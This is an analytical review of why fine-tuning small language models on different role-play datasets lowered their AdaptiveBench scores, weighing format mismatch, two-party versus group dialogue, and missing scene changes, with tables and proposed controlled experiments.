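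Other models may be less sensitive to the template. A model trained the same way from the base model Qwen2.5-7B scored between 68.40 and 72.80 in mathematics with all three templates. The comparison covers only trained models, so some of the sensitivity may have existed before training.

The team also suspected the format in another case. After training on a different set of logic puzzles, all with much the same layout, the instruction-tuned model's score on a number game fell from 24.35 to 2.47. Training on knights and knaves puzzles had raised the score from 24.35 to 33.95, so training on puzzles does not always cause this loss.

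These results are a reason for caution about AdaptiveBench, because it used the same prompt for every model, regardless of the output format each had learned. They do not show how much of the drop in role-play performance came from the prompt. AdaptiveBench has no exact answers for a program to check against, and a language model grader can give credit for a good line even if it is in the wrong brackets.

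### How much of the loss is about surroundings

If the scores fell because the outputs left out the surroundings, the two environment scores should account for most of the drop. The table sorts the changes in all twelve sub-scores into three groups and gives the total for each. Internal coherence and compliance have their own row because their scoring criteria also mention the brackets and tags.

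| Loss in points | Beyond Dialogue | Crab | CoSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two environment scores | 4.72 (22%) | 2.96 (17%) | 1.49 (57%) |
| Internal coherence and compliance | 4.75 (23%) | 3.44 (19%) | 0.14 (5%) |
| Other eight scores | 11.63 (55%) | 11.52 (64%) | 0.97 (37%) |
| **Net loss** | **21.10** | **17.92** | **2.60** |

CoSER fits the explanation fairly well. Environmental awareness fell by 0.67 and environmental utilization by 0.82, which together make up 57% of the net loss. Without these two drops, the average would have fallen by 0.09 instead of 0.22, and a drop of 0.09 is too small to tell from chance with 100 dialogues.

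The score for compliance with instructions rose by 0.10 after training on CoSER. That is only about one standard error, so compliance probably did not change much, although one might expect it to fall if the model left out a required part. In the one dialogue that Xu and colleagues print from this model, Amaris never describes the surroundings in angle brackets. If that omission is typical, GPT-5-Chat deducted few points for it under compliance and mainly lowered the environment scores.

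For Crab, the two environment scores account for 17% of the drop in average score, the same share as if all twelve scores had fallen equally. For Beyond Dialogue, they account for 22%. Even if the environment scores had not fallen, the two models would have averaged about 7.1 and 7.0, far below the starting model's 8.37. Leaving out the surroundings therefore cannot explain most of either model's decline.

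A broader version of the explanation could still be right, because Beyond Dialogue and Crab also lack characters' thoughts, and Beyond Dialogue lacks actions too. Thoughts show a character's motives, so GPT-5-Chat has less evidence for almost every score when a model writes only speech.

But if the missing parts caused most of the damage, Crab should have lost less than Beyond Dialogue, because Crab's responses include actions. On the eight scores that don't measure surroundings or markup, the two lost an average of 1.44 and 1.45 points. Nearly all of Crab's small advantage comes from the other four scores, so including actions seems to have helped with the scores closest to formatting and hardly at all with the rest. However, the datasets also differ in language, size and sources, and these differences could have offset a benefit from actions.

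The remaining loss from training on CoSER may also be a real decline in performance. CharacterBench doesn't measure surroundings, yet the training lowered scores on that benchmark from 3.00 to 2.68 for human-likeness and from 3.06 to 2.78 for engagement.

### CoSER compared with AdaRPSet-Extracted

In the nearest thing to a controlled comparison, the AdaMARP team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CoSER and, separately, on AdaRPSet-Extracted, the half of their own data that comes from novels rather than synthetic scenes. Xu and colleagues followed CoSER in choosing books and in using a language model to extract scenes with several characters. One important difference is that AdaRPSet-Extracted puts descriptions of the surroundings inside the characters' messages.

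| Sub-score | Before training | CoSER | AdaRPSet-Extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental awareness | 8.24 | 7.57 | 8.24 |
| Environmental utilization | 7.33 | 6.51 | 7.36 |
| Speaking style | 7.70 | 7.52 | 8.00 |
| Narrative attractiveness | 7.73 | 7.51 | 7.96 |
| Compliance with instructions | 9.23 | 9.33 | 9.42 |
| **Average of all twelve** | **8.37** | **8.15** | **8.49** |

Training on AdaRPSet-Extracted barely changed either environment score, while training on CoSER lowered both. The gaps between the two trained models are at least six standard errors, so chance differences between dialogues are very unlikely to explain them. We would expect this result from a format mismatch, because the starting model could already describe its surroundings when prompted, and it kept doing so after training on responses that did the same.

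However, the difference in environment scores accounts for only 37% of the total gap between the two trained models. AdaRPSet-Extracted must therefore have some other advantage, which could also have raised the environment scores.

AdaRPSet's profiles have seven parts, including a description of the character's speaking style, which CoSER's profiles lack. This may be one reason for the 0.48 gap in speaking style, the largest gap outside the environment scores.

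AdaRPSet and CoSER also used different models to extract their dialogues. AdaRPSet used GPT-5-Chat, which is also the judge, but CoSER cannot have used it because CoSER came out six months before GPT-5. Any bias in the judge toward its own writing would therefore favor AdaRPSet-Extracted. GPT-5-Chat was also instructed to preserve detail in the characters' actions instead of cutting them to a word or two. Detailed actions can raise the environment scores even without any text in angle brackets.

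The datasets also differ greatly in size. *CoSER* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) draws on 771 books, while AdaRPSet-Extracted covers only 81 and has about a seventh as many characters. The smaller set's 12,525 training dialogues come from 4,443 scenes, because the team reused scenes with a different main character each time. The smaller dataset gave the better result, so the CoSER version did not do worse for lack of data. But eight passes through CoSER involve more than twice as many updates, which gives the model more time to drift from its starting point.

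The contrast nearly disappears with another starting checkpoint. After training on AdaRPSet-Extracted, which uses the required format, the base model Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.75 for environmental awareness and 6.83 for environmental utilization. CoSER's released model from the same family scored 7.72 and 6.71. The AdaRPSet-trained model also followed instructions much less well, scoring 6.45 for compliance compared with CoSER's 9.16. This comparison is less controlled than the one with Qwen because CoSER's developers used their own training recipe and, as Xu and colleagues note, included a large amount of general instruction data, which AdaRPSet lacks. Still, it suggests that training on the right format does not help much if the model has not learned to follow instructions.

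### A missing habit or a lost ability

A lower environment score could mean that the model can no longer keep track of a scene, or only that it no longer describes the scene unless explicitly asked to. Both are problems for an application that needs the descriptions, but the second should be easier to fix, perhaps with a different prompt or a few extra training examples.

The scoring criteria do not make the distinction clear. For environmental awareness, GPT-5-Chat checks whether the character's actions fit the physical setting and whether past changes persist (for example, whether a door that was kicked open stays open). Marta could meet both conditions without mentioning the weather. But GPT-5-Chat gives high scores only for explicit evidence, so a character who says nothing about her surroundings will score lower than one who describes them correctly.

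Environmental utilization rewards sensory details and the use of objects. These can appear in actions as well as in angle brackets, so a model trained on Crab or CoSER can still earn points. In the printed Crab dialogue, Amaris drops a piece of glass, it shatters, and her fingers brush Cassian's as they pick up the pieces. This uses an object well without special markup, although Xu and colleagues say the Crab version underuses the environment.

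The formatting in the starting model's dialogue is also less consistent than its scores suggest. The model puts surroundings in angle brackets in all five of Inaya's messages but in none of Amaris's, although Amaris is the character GPT-5-Chat scores. Amaris does mention a red shard catching the light, but without markup, so it reads as if she were saying it aloud. One dialogue can't show how often this happens. Counting angle brackets in the main character's messages across all 100 dialogues, before and after training, would show whether training on CoSER removed this markup.

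### Tests that would tell them apart

The simplest test is to show the model more examples of the format. AdaptiveBench's prompt already includes a short example of surroundings, "the wind picks up". A tester could add several complete messages from other characters, each with all four parts, and give the same examples to the starting model. If the gap between the two models closed, fine-tuning had mostly changed the model's default format. If both models described the surroundings but the fine-tuned one described them badly, for instance by contradicting an earlier statement that the door was open, it had probably lost some ability.

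The fine-tuned model might still omit the surroundings, just as mT5 kept answering "True" or "False" despite the worked example. The tester could then write the opening angle bracket and let the model continue. If the model then writes a fitting description, it can still describe the scene, even though instructions no longer get it to start a description.

Scoring the dialogues again with only the brackets deleted, and the words inside them kept, would show whether the judge reacts to the symbols themselves. Deleting everything except speech would remove the advantage of models that write more thoughts and actions, but it can put those models at a disadvantage instead. In the printed CoSER dialogue, five of Amaris's ten messages contain only thoughts and actions, such as turning away or reaching for her cello, so half of her messages would be blank. It would be fairer to ask both models for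 speech alone from the start and to leave out the environment scores.

In two of those silent messages, Amaris thinks "I can't let myself feel", and little happens in the scene. This is a separate problem that has little to do with surroundings, and better formatting would not fix it.

A tester could also run each model in the format it learned. For CoSER, this means using its own prompts and leaving descriptions of the surroundings to separate messages. According to *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), CoSER's benchmark scores storyline consistency, storyline quality, human-likeness and fidelity to the character, with no separate score for surroundings.

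*ACTOR* illustrates how the results might differ with excerpts from one scene in CoSER's evaluation, in which characters discuss the design of a dome. In the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct output, one character addresses himself by name, and two characters give almost the same description of a handshake. The CoSER-8B output avoids the repetition and includes a question about the dome's shape before the conversation turns to general reassurance. The excerpts were selected, and CoSER-8B started from a Llama model, so they do not show what training on CoSER does to Qwen. Testing that would require running Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its CoSER-trained version in both formats. If the CoSER-trained version did worse only in AdaptiveBench's format, a format mismatch would be the likely cause. If it did worse in both, the training must have harmed something else.

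The most direct experiment would change the training data instead of the test. A developer could delete all the text in angle brackets from the target responses in AdaRPSet-Extracted, then train the same starting checkpoint separately on the original and edited versions. The characters, scenes, profiles and extraction model would be identical, so a gap in the environment scores could come only from the deleted text or from the shorter responses. Deleting the thoughts next, and then the actions, would complete Marta's four formats and show how much each deletion lowers the scores.

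## Checking for a mismatch in who speaks to whom

A model can write all four kinds of text correctly and still have its character answer the wrong person. Xu and colleagues' second explanation, an interaction mismatch, would produce such errors. Beyond Dialogue and Crab contain two-party dialogues, while AdaptiveBench has casts of several characters.

### What a model can learn from two-party dialogue

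In a two-party dialogue, the latest message always comes from the same partner and is meant for the character, who speaks next. A model can therefore predict the target response without working out who is talking to whom. SFT rewards only the prediction, so it doesn't train the model to track speakers and addressees.

Larger groups require that check. With three listeners, a remark may be for any one of them, any two or all three, which makes seven possible audiences. The words alone often don't show which audience is meant. In *Know Your Role, Take Your Turn*, Jin, Yen and colleagues (2026) studied dialogue from television series and found no explicit sign of the addressee in 71% of lines in a Chinese collection and 79% in an English one.

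### A four-person scene in a chat template

Most chat templates have only two roles, the user and the assistant. AdaRPSet fits a larger cast into these roles by making one character the assistant and assigning all the other characters and the scene manager's announcements to the user role. Each message begins with the speaker's name and a colon.

Suppose the model plays Marta, the invented lighthouse keeper, who is in her kitchen with her brother Piet and two guests, Tomas and Ilse. Tomas asks Marta when the boat leaves, and then Piet tells Ilse, "You can't leave your bags there." Both messages are on the user's side, so only the names and the content distinguish them. Marta speaks next and should answer Tomas. A model trained on pairs may have her answer Piet instead, because the latest message in its training was always addressed to its character.

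| Error | What the model might write for Marta | AdaptiveBench score most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a remark meant for someone else | She apologizes to Piet about the bags | Response to what others say and do |
| Ignores a person who spoke to her | She never tells Tomas about the boat | Response to what others say and do |
| Speaks for another character | Her message goes on to include Ilse's reply | Compliance with instructions |
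| Misses a newcomer | A coastguard officer walks in and she takes no notice | Awareness of relationships |
| Loses track of relationships | She treats Piet as a paying guest | Awareness of relationships |

The last error can also come from a vague prompt. Jin and colleagues found that when a model was told only which character had the higher status, its replies could suit the status but not the relationship. For example, a character might call their mother by her first name.

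### Whether the losses are in the right scores

The two scores for dealing with other people fell sharply after training on the two-party datasets but hardly changed after training on CoSER or AdaRPSet-Extracted, which both contain multi-role scenes.

| Change in score | Beyond Dialogue | Crab | CoSER | AdaRPSet-Extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers in the training dialogues | two | two | several | several |
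| Response to what others say and do | −1.33 | −1.36 | −0.12 | +0.08 |
| Awareness of relationships | −1.24 | −1.41 | −0.02 | +0.16 |
| Average of six other scores | −1.51 | −1.46 | −0.14 | +0.16 |

The last row, which averages the scores for style, fluency, fidelity to the profile, stability of motives, narrative attractiveness and stability over time, makes this pattern less convincing. The two interpersonal scores fell slightly less than these six, but they should have fallen further if confusion about who speaks to whom had caused most of the damage. Other differences between the datasets, such as length and format, could also have produced the same split.

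Confusion about speakers could still lower the other scores indirectly, since a character who answers for someone else also seems less faithful to her profile. Speaking for others also counts against compliance, which fell by 2.52 points after training on Beyond Dialogue. But GPT-5-Chat includes brackets and message length in the same score, so the drop can't be used to measure how often the model wrote someone else's lines.

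On CharacterBench, the model writes a single reply to one user, so an interaction mismatch should do little harm. But the score for behaving consistently with what the user is like or expects fell from 3.52 to 3.22 after training on Beyond Dialogue and to 3.23 after training on either Crab or CoSER. The multi-role dataset did no better than the two-party ones, and some of the decline in how the model deals with other people must therefore have another cause.

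Multi-role training also gave no clear advantage with another model family. In CharacterArena, the CoSER version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct beat the Crab version in 65% of comparisons. For Llama-3.1-8B, the Crab version won 52% of comparisons against the version released by CoSER's developers, which is effectively a tie.

### Who spoke in the printed dialogues

The four sample dialogues raise a more basic problem. The cast is Amaris, Cassian and Inaya, but Inaya never speaks in the Crab dialogue or the CoSER dialogue. Amaris and Cassian alternate for all 18 messages in the first and all 20 in the second, so any errors there happened in what was effectively a two-party dialogue.

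In the CoSER version, Cassian suggests a break and a walk by the ocean, and Amaris nods silently and returns to her work. Earlier, he tells her he is glad to see the changes in her art, and she replies that "the waveforms are coming together well," although nobody has mentioned waveforms. Amaris fails to respond to Cassian in both exchanges, but neither failure involves a third character.

Xu and colleagues also write that the CoSER version sometimes lets Inaya "overstep" by mediating between the other two. The printed CoSER dialogue cannot support this, since she has no lines in it. She openly urges the pair together in the starting model's dialogue.

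The starting model makes the clearest multi-role errors of the four. Inaya's first message opens with the thought that Cassian makes her feel vulnerable, which fits Amaris, not Inaya. Later, Cassian says "Let's embrace this, together" and thinks "With Inaya by our side." Amaris repeats both word for word, though she could not have heard the thought. Inaya then repeats the spoken line. A tester who checked for such mistakes only after fine-tuning might wrongly blame the training for them.

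The scene manager chooses who speaks, so Inaya's silence was its decision, but the actor can influence that choice. In the dialogue from the model trained on all of AdaRPSet, Amaris mentions Inaya and later describes a knock at the door. In her next message she describes Inaya's laughter as the door opens, and the manager then gives Inaya the turn. A model that never mentions absent characters may end up in easier, two-person scenes. Counting the speakers in each of the 100 dialogues would show how much of AdaptiveBench tests groups. To compare models fairly, a tester would also have to fix the order of speakers in advance.

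### Training a model to choose the next speaker

Xu and colleagues trained separate models to act as scene manager. They started from the synthetic dialogues in AdaRPSet, which already included decisions to change the scene or add a character. Before each character's message, they inserted a decision to pick that character, with a reason written by GPT-5-Chat. The resulting dataset, AdaSMSet, has about 23 such choices per dialogue. In the test, Doubao-1.5-Pro-Character played all the characters, and only the manager varied.

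| Score | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | After training | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene understanding | 7.55 | 7.96 | 7.65 | 8.23 |
| Speaker discipline | 8.35 | 8.21 | 8.42 | 8.25 |
| Judgment in adding characters | 7.25 | 8.00 | 7.34 | 8.64 |
| Overall | 7.52 | 7.93 | 7.63 | 8.37 |

Speaker discipline covers rules such as never picking the same character twice in a row and returning to the user within three or four turns. Its score fell slightly even though picking speakers was by far the most common decision in the training data. The team attributes the drop to the models learning GPT-5-Chat's turn-taking patterns. GPT-5-Chat scored 8.15 as a manager, and both trained models moved toward that level. However, the 7B model's drop of 0.14 is smaller than one standard error, so it may be noise. The overall gain of 0.41 is more than three standard errors.

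These results compare the same checkpoints before and after fine-tuning, but on outputting decisions rather than acting. They show that an instruction-tuned model can learn to direct a group scene, but not whether two-party training makes it a worse actor. The scores for speaker discipline also depend heavily on the judge. GPT-5-Chat gave Doubao-1.5-Pro-Character 7.39 as a manager, while Gemini-2.5-Pro gave it 3.16. Only GPT-5-Chat, which had also written the training dialogues, judged the trained managers.

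### Studies that train on group dialogue

The best evidence that two-party data leave a gap comes from an older model. Wei, Shuster and colleagues (*Multi-Party Chat*, 2023) paid people to play fantasy characters in groups of three and collected 10,917 conversations into a dataset called MultiLIGHT. They fine-tuned R2C2, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, on different combinations of MultiLIGHT and two collections of two-party role-play from the same text game.

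The metric was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 17 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Training data | LIGHT (two-party) | LIGHT Wild (two-party) | MultiLIGHT (groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIGHT | 14.51 | 15.87 | 17.46 |
| LIGHT and LIGHT Wild | 13.64 | 14.08 | 17.44 |
| All three | 13.62 | 14.25 | 13.25 |

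Adding a second two-party dataset improved predictions for two-party dialogue but not for group dialogue. Adding the group conversations reduced group perplexity by about a quarter and left the two-party results almost unchanged. Training only on groups also made two-party predictions worse than training on two-party dialogue did. Among versions that predicted both the next speaker and the message, perplexities on the two-party datasets were 16.95 and 19.05 after group-only training, compared with about 14 on both after two-party training.

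Some of the improvement may come from MultiLIGHT's vocabulary and style, since training on any dataset helps a model predict similar text. The study also shows that the model lacked a skill, not that role-play training removed it. The comparison does not include R2C2's group perplexity before any role-play training, and R2C2 was not an instruction-tuned model.

Two much larger models in the same study come closer to showing a loss. BlenderBot 3 is a version of OPT-175B, a base model, with further training on mostly two-party dialogue. Its word overlap with human replies was higher than OPT's on LIGHT (15.95 vs. 13.35) but lower on the group conversations (13.36 vs. 14.07). Wei and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward two-party dialogue. But they had put examples of group conversations in OPT's prompt, which may explain its higher overlap on those conversations. BlenderBot 3 also had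 better perplexity on them.

In live conversations, people played one character alongside two played by models, and marked each message for errors. They found mistaken identity in 25.5% of messages from an earlier model trained on two-party role-play, and in 2.2% from the R2C2 version trained on all three datasets. The two systems had different underlying models, so the improvement can't be attributed to the group data alone. Choosing the next speaker with a trained model instead of at random made no significant difference to the ratings. In open-ended scenes like these, keeping the characters distinct seems to matter more than speaking order.

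Group conversation data can also be narrow. *MPCEval* (2026), a benchmark for multi-party conversation, states that the method trained on MultiLIGHT often reproduces patterns from its training data and generalizes poorly to other topics and kinds of interaction.

Two newer studies also report results before and after training. In one, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to name everyone a line was meant for. Its share of fully correct answers on the Chinese dialogues rose from 61% to 81%, and adding the characters' relationships to the prompt raised accuracy further. The model can evidently learn to identify listeners, but the same television characters appeared in both the training and test dialogues, and labeling a line is easier than answering it in character.

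*MultiTalk* (2026) studies speech models that can listen and talk at the same time. Training one of them, Moshiko-7B, on long conversations with several speakers raised its score on a multi-party test from 2.41 to 8.56. A model with about four times as many parameters scored 2.81, which the paper attributes to the field's reliance on two-party training data. The new data were also longer and bilingual, so the number of speakers was not the only change.

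### Studies that show only that groups are hard

*SocialBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested role-play models on individual skills, such as remembering a conversation, and on behavior in groups of up to ten characters. The group questions were multiple-choice, and the model had to pick the behavior that suited a character's cooperative, neutral or uncooperative disposition. Every model did worse as the number of characters increased.

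Some commercial role-play models also scored lower than general models from the same company, and the gap was wider on group questions. Baichuan-NPC-Turbo averaged 19 points lower than Baichuan-2-Turbo on the individual tests and 28 points lower on the group questions. For CharGLM-3 and GLM-3-Turbo, the gaps were about 4 and 5 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that the role-play models had become biased toward character dialogue and followed instructions less well. But Xingchen-Plus, another role-play model, had the highest average. Nobody tested the same model before and after role-play training, and two products from one company may differ in many other ways.

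CoSER's own simulations are closer to acting, since the model plays literary characters in a given situation. Language models then look for specific flaws and rate each one's severity from 1 to 5. According to *ACTOR*, CoSER's training closely resembles this test, because the model reads the other characters' lines, writes one character's response, and practices predicting the next speaker. A good score would therefore show that the training works for its own kind of scene, but not what two-party training does to an instruction-tuned model. *ACTOR* also reports an overall improvement on these simulations from training that did not use CoSER's data or procedures, so matching the test's form of interaction may not be the only way to get better at group scenes.

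### The missing experiment

No study covered here trains one instruction-tuned model on two versions of the same scenes that differ only in the number of speakers. A developer could build such a pair of datasets from AdaRPSet-Extracted. In the two-party version of Marta's scene, Tomas would speak Piet's and Ilse's lines. Marta's lines would stay the same except for names and other small repairs. Because the SFT loss covers only her lines, both versions would train the model to produce nearly the same text in the same format. The number of messages would also stay the same.

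The developer would train the same starting checkpoint on each version, then test both models on new two-person and four-person scenes. Let *P*<sub>2</sub> and *P*<sub>4</sub> be the scores of the model trained on pairs in those two settings, and *G*<sub>2</sub> and *G*<sub>4</sub> the scores of the model trained on groups. The effect of the mismatch is

$$(G_4 - P_4) - (G_2 - P_2)$$

If the model trained on groups scored 8.4 with both two and four people, and the model trained on pairs scored 8.4 with two but 7.4 with four, the effect of the mismatch would be 1.0. If the model trained on pairs scored 7.4 in both settings, the effect would be zero, and the damage would have come from something else, perhaps awkward rewriting. Testing the starting checkpoint on the same scenes would show whether training on pairs had made the model worse or had only failed to improve it.

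This comparison involves four averages instead of two, so it needs about twice as many dialogues for the same precision. Detecting an effect of 0.5 points takes roughly 80 dialogues per model and setting, and detecting one of 0.2 points takes roughly 500. Counting the errors in Marta's table might reveal a difference with fewer dialogues, because a judge can usually tell whether Tomas got an answer about the boat more reliably than it can choose between scores of 7 and 8.

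## Checking for situations missing from the training data

A character that uses the right format and answers the right person can still respond poorly when the story moves somewhere new. Xu and colleagues' third explanation for the lower scores is a *distribution mismatch*: the three datasets contain few changes of scene or cast, while AdaptiveBench's scene manager can make either change at any point. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training inputs and its inputs in use.

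### What a scene change does to the input

Suppose Marta's scene opens in her kitchen, and after twelve messages the manager moves everyone to the pier. AdaMARP keeps the kitchen description in the history and adds the pier description as another message on the user's side. The model's input now describes two places, and the model has to infer that the later one is current. If a coastguard officer then arrives, another message gives the officer's name, profile and motive, whereas every other character's profile is in the system prompt, before the dialogue.

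If the setting never changes during the conversations in a dataset, the opening description is still accurate whenever the character speaks. A model trained on that dataset might keep following the opening description even after the setting changes. For example, it might have Marta reach for the kettle described in the opening scene while she is standing on a pier.

SFT does little to correct a weakness that affects few training tokens. As a hypothetical example, suppose the average loss per token is 2.0 in ordinary responses and 3.0 in responses after a scene change. If 1% of the training tokens come after a change, the overall loss is 2.01, and handling changes as well as ordinary responses would lower it by only 0.01. If 40% of the tokens come after a change when the model is in use, the overall loss there is 2.4.

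Situations missing from the training data explain a failure to improve more easily than a loss of ability. With a format mismatch, the training examples directly lower the probability of an angle bracket. But a dataset without scene changes contains no wrong reactions to them, so training on it could damage the starting checkpoint's ability to handle them only indirectly, by changing shared weights.

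### Training with and without scene changes

Xu and colleagues trained two models on AdaRPSet-Extracted, the half of their data that comes from novels, and then trained fresh copies on the full dataset. GPT-5-Chat wrote the stories in the other half, AdaRPSet-Synthesis, with instructions to include at least one scene change and one new character in each. The finished dialogues average about one scene change and one new character.

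| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.37 | not reported |
| Book scenes | 8.49 | 7.70 |
| Book scenes and synthetic scenes | 8.72 | 8.89 |

Qwen's score rose by 0.12 after training on the book scenes, which contain few scene changes. This suggests that a lack of scene changes is not enough to harm an instruction-tuned model. The standard error of the difference is at most 0.11, so the gain could be chance, but a true loss as large as the 0.22 seen with CoSER is very unlikely. CoSER also consists of book scenes with few scene changes, so its loss must have another cause, or at least an additional one, such as the missing markup for surroundings.

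A single dialogue may account for much of the small gain. Qwen's standard deviations fall by about half after training on book scenes, except for compliance. One dialogue before training that scored zero on all eleven measures other than compliance would produce this pattern. Without it, the gain from book scenes would shrink to about 0.05. Xu and colleagues interpret the smaller deviations as a sign of more stable behavior, but the deviations rise again after training on the full dataset.

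The result is also a net effect, so AdaRPSet's detailed profiles and consistent format could have helped the model enough to hide some harm from the missing situations. The book scenes may not be completely static, either. GPT-5-Chat extracted them with instructions to put changes of setting in angle brackets, so some dialogues may change location without an announcement from the manager. Xu and colleagues do not report how many do.

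AdaptiveBench may contain few changes of place or cast, judging by the four printed dialogues. Its scene manager, GPT-4o-mini, scored lowest of all twelve managers on its judgment in adding characters. That score falls both for failing to add a needed character and for adding a pointless one, so it doesn't show how many were added. If most test dialogues stayed in one place with one cast, AdaptiveBench could not measure much harm from a distribution mismatch, and such a mismatch could not explain much of the loss in its scores.

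### What else the synthetic scenes added

The further gain from 8.49 to 8.72 is at least two standard errors, so it is probably real. But the synthetic scenes differ from the book scenes in many ways besides their scene changes, so the scene changes may not be what caused the gain.

| | Book scenes | Synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues | 12,525 | 9,900 |
| Messages | 177,157 | 273,078 |
| Average messages per dialogue | 14.1 | 27.6 |
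| Characters | 2,608 | 29,701 |
| Source of the stories | novels | GPT-5-Chat |
| Announced scene changes per dialogue | none after the opening | about one |

Adding the synthetic scenes gives the dataset two and a half times as many messages and the model about 80% more updates. It also introduces a possible bias, since the judge may favor its own writing.

The count of 9,900 stories is probably right, although the paper's description of the split implies 900. The paper describes 50 stories for each of 20 themes, with 5 per theme held out. If there were 500 stories per theme instead, holding out 5 per theme would leave exactly 9,900.

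The separate scores are not clear evidence that the scene changes caused the gains either. Environmental awareness, which covers reactions to a new scene, rose by 0.30, and awareness of relationships, which covers reactions to newcomers, rose by 0.15. The average gain was 0.23, and the largest gains were in narrative attractiveness (0.42) and stability of motives (0.41). The two interaction scores rose by only 0.10 and 0.15, although Xu and colleagues write that the gains were more pronounced for interaction and narrative. More eventful stories in GPT-5-Chat's style could have produced the same pattern.

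Llama-3.1-8B gained much more from the synthetic scenes, 1.19 points. But it is a base model, and Xu and colleagues left out its score before training because it could not reliably follow the required format. The result therefore compares two training sets and cannot show whether either made the model better or worse than the starting checkpoint. Llama's largest gain was in compliance, from 6.45 to 9.49, followed by fluency, from 7.50 to 8.93. Practice with scene changes is unlikely to explain the gain in fluency. Llama probably needed more examples of ordinary, well-formed responses, which the synthetic scenes also supplied.

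A developer could isolate the effect of scene changes by having a language model write each synthetic story twice, at the same length. In one version, Marta and her guests would stay in the kitchen, and in the other they would move to the pier and meet the officer. The developer would train separate copies of the same starting checkpoint on the two versions, then test both models and the original checkpoint in scenes where the changes follow a fixed script instead of a manager's decisions.

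If the model trained on static stories did worse than the checkpoint only after a change, the missing situations would have reduced its performance. If it did about as well as the checkpoint but worse than the model trained on changing stories, they would only have kept it from improving.

### Testing unfamiliar users, characters and dialogues

In their December 2025 study, Li and colleagues varied the test instead of the training data. Their dataset, RPGBench, contains four sets of test samples and 5,274 training dialogues, all between English-language users and real people. They fine-tuned eleven models on these dialogues.

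| Test | Difference from training | Test samples |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | none, apart from new samples | 2,637 |
| User shift | users with German, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese or Korean backgrounds | 4,860 |
| Character shift | fictional characters from literature, film, theater and games | 5,934 |
| Dialogue shift | recombined dialogues | 1,340 |

In one familiar example, a user who loves lakes and paddle boarding asks the pianist Yiruma how to put emotion into a travel blog. In the character-shift example, the same user talks to Captain Elara Voss, an invented explorer of space and alien oceans.

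The dialogue shift takes two forms. The first merges two four-turn dialogues into an eight-turn dialogue that may jump between topics. The second changes a word or phrase in the last question, such as "travel blog" to "poetry blog", so that the right answer changes too. Neither involves a new place or a third speaker, so RPGBench doesn't test the changes Xu and colleagues had in mind.

The user shift changes more than the user's background. In the German example, the dialogue is in German, and a long profile of the user's values, habits and communication style replaces a few short sentences about lakes. A model could do worse because of the culture, the language or the length of the profile.

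Li and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far the tests were from the training data. The eleven models' win rates fell as that distance grew.

### Measuring the distance from the training data

Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of an input *x* in training, *Q*(*x*) its probability in the test, and *M*(*x*) the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P\|Q)=\frac12\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)}+\frac12\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}$$

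With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the training data and the data in use is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. Suppose 2% of training dialogues and 50% of dialogues in use have a scene change. If we count only whether a dialogue has one, the training distribution *P* is (0.02, 0.98), the distribution in use *Q* is (0.5, 0.5), and their average *M* is (0.26, 0.74). The Kullback–Leibler divergence from *M* is about 0.32 for *P* and 0.19 for *Q*. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of these two values, about 0.26.

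The divergence describes the inputs, so for the responses the team used mutual information, which measures how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the response. A compliment that would suit any user has less mutual information with the input than a reply about paddle boarding in Yiruma's reflective style.

A model's score is the mutual information between the inputs and the model's responses, minus that between the inputs and the reference responses. Li and colleagues subtract the score on unfamiliar inputs from the score on familiar ones and call the difference R-EMID, short for reasoning-based effective mutual information difference.

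One language model first writes an analysis of the features that a good response should have, which is the "reasoning" in the name. Another model then estimates mutual information by comparing how probable each response is given its own input with how probable it is given the inputs of other samples. The mutual information is high if the response is much more probable given its own input.

Across 121 combinations of model and shift, this measure correlated strongly with the LLM judges' scores, while the version without the analysis correlated only weakly. However, the printed prompt for the analysis includes the reference response. An analysis based on that response would make it easier to predict, which may explain part of the improvement in estimating probabilities.

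### A limit on the fall

Li and colleagues also derived an upper bound on R-EMID, meant as a worst case for how far a model's performance can fall:

$$\text{R-EMID}\leq\sqrt{\frac23}\,\hat H\left(\sqrt{D_u}+\sqrt{D_a}+\sqrt{D_d}\right)+8\Delta^{1/4}$$

*D*<sub>*u*</sub>, *D*<sub>*a*</sub> and *D*<sub>*d*</sub> are the Jensen–Shannon divergences between training and test for the users, the characters and the dialogue histories. A scene change would be part of the dialogue history. *Ĥ* is the largest total, for any input, of the uncertainty about the right response and the uncertainty in the model's own response. A shift can therefore do more harm when many responses are possible. Δ is an upper limit on how far the model's responses, taken together, differ from the reference responses on the familiar and unfamiliar tests. It accounts for errors that the model makes even without a shift.

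The formula assumes that the right response to a given input is the same in training and in use. A format mismatch can break this assumption. For example, if training prompts require descriptions of the surroundings but the training responses omit them, a response treated as right in training would be wrong in the application.

The bound can also be too low because the proof compares users, characters and dialogues separately and leaves out changes in how they combine. Suppose that children always talk to pirates and adults always talk to doctors in training, but the pairings are reversed in use. If the overall mix of users and the overall mix of characters stay the same, *D*<sub>*u*</sub> and *D*<sub>*a*</sub> are both zero, even though every pairing is new. Li and colleagues argue that such changes matter less in role-play than changes in the users, characters or dialogues themselves.

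For a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, the estimated bounds were 0.112 to 0.115 for the user shifts, 0.108 to 0.109 for the character shifts and about 0.101 for the dialogue shifts (recombined dialogues). The user shifts carry the greatest risk by this measure, but their bounds are at most 14% higher than those for the dialogue shifts.

The values are also surprisingly small. If Δ were only 0.01, the last term of the formula alone would be about 2.5. A total near 0.11 would require Δ to be less than one ten-millionth, which is implausible for real responses. The estimates must involve some rescaling or approximation, so they are more useful for ranking the shifts than as literal limits on the damage.

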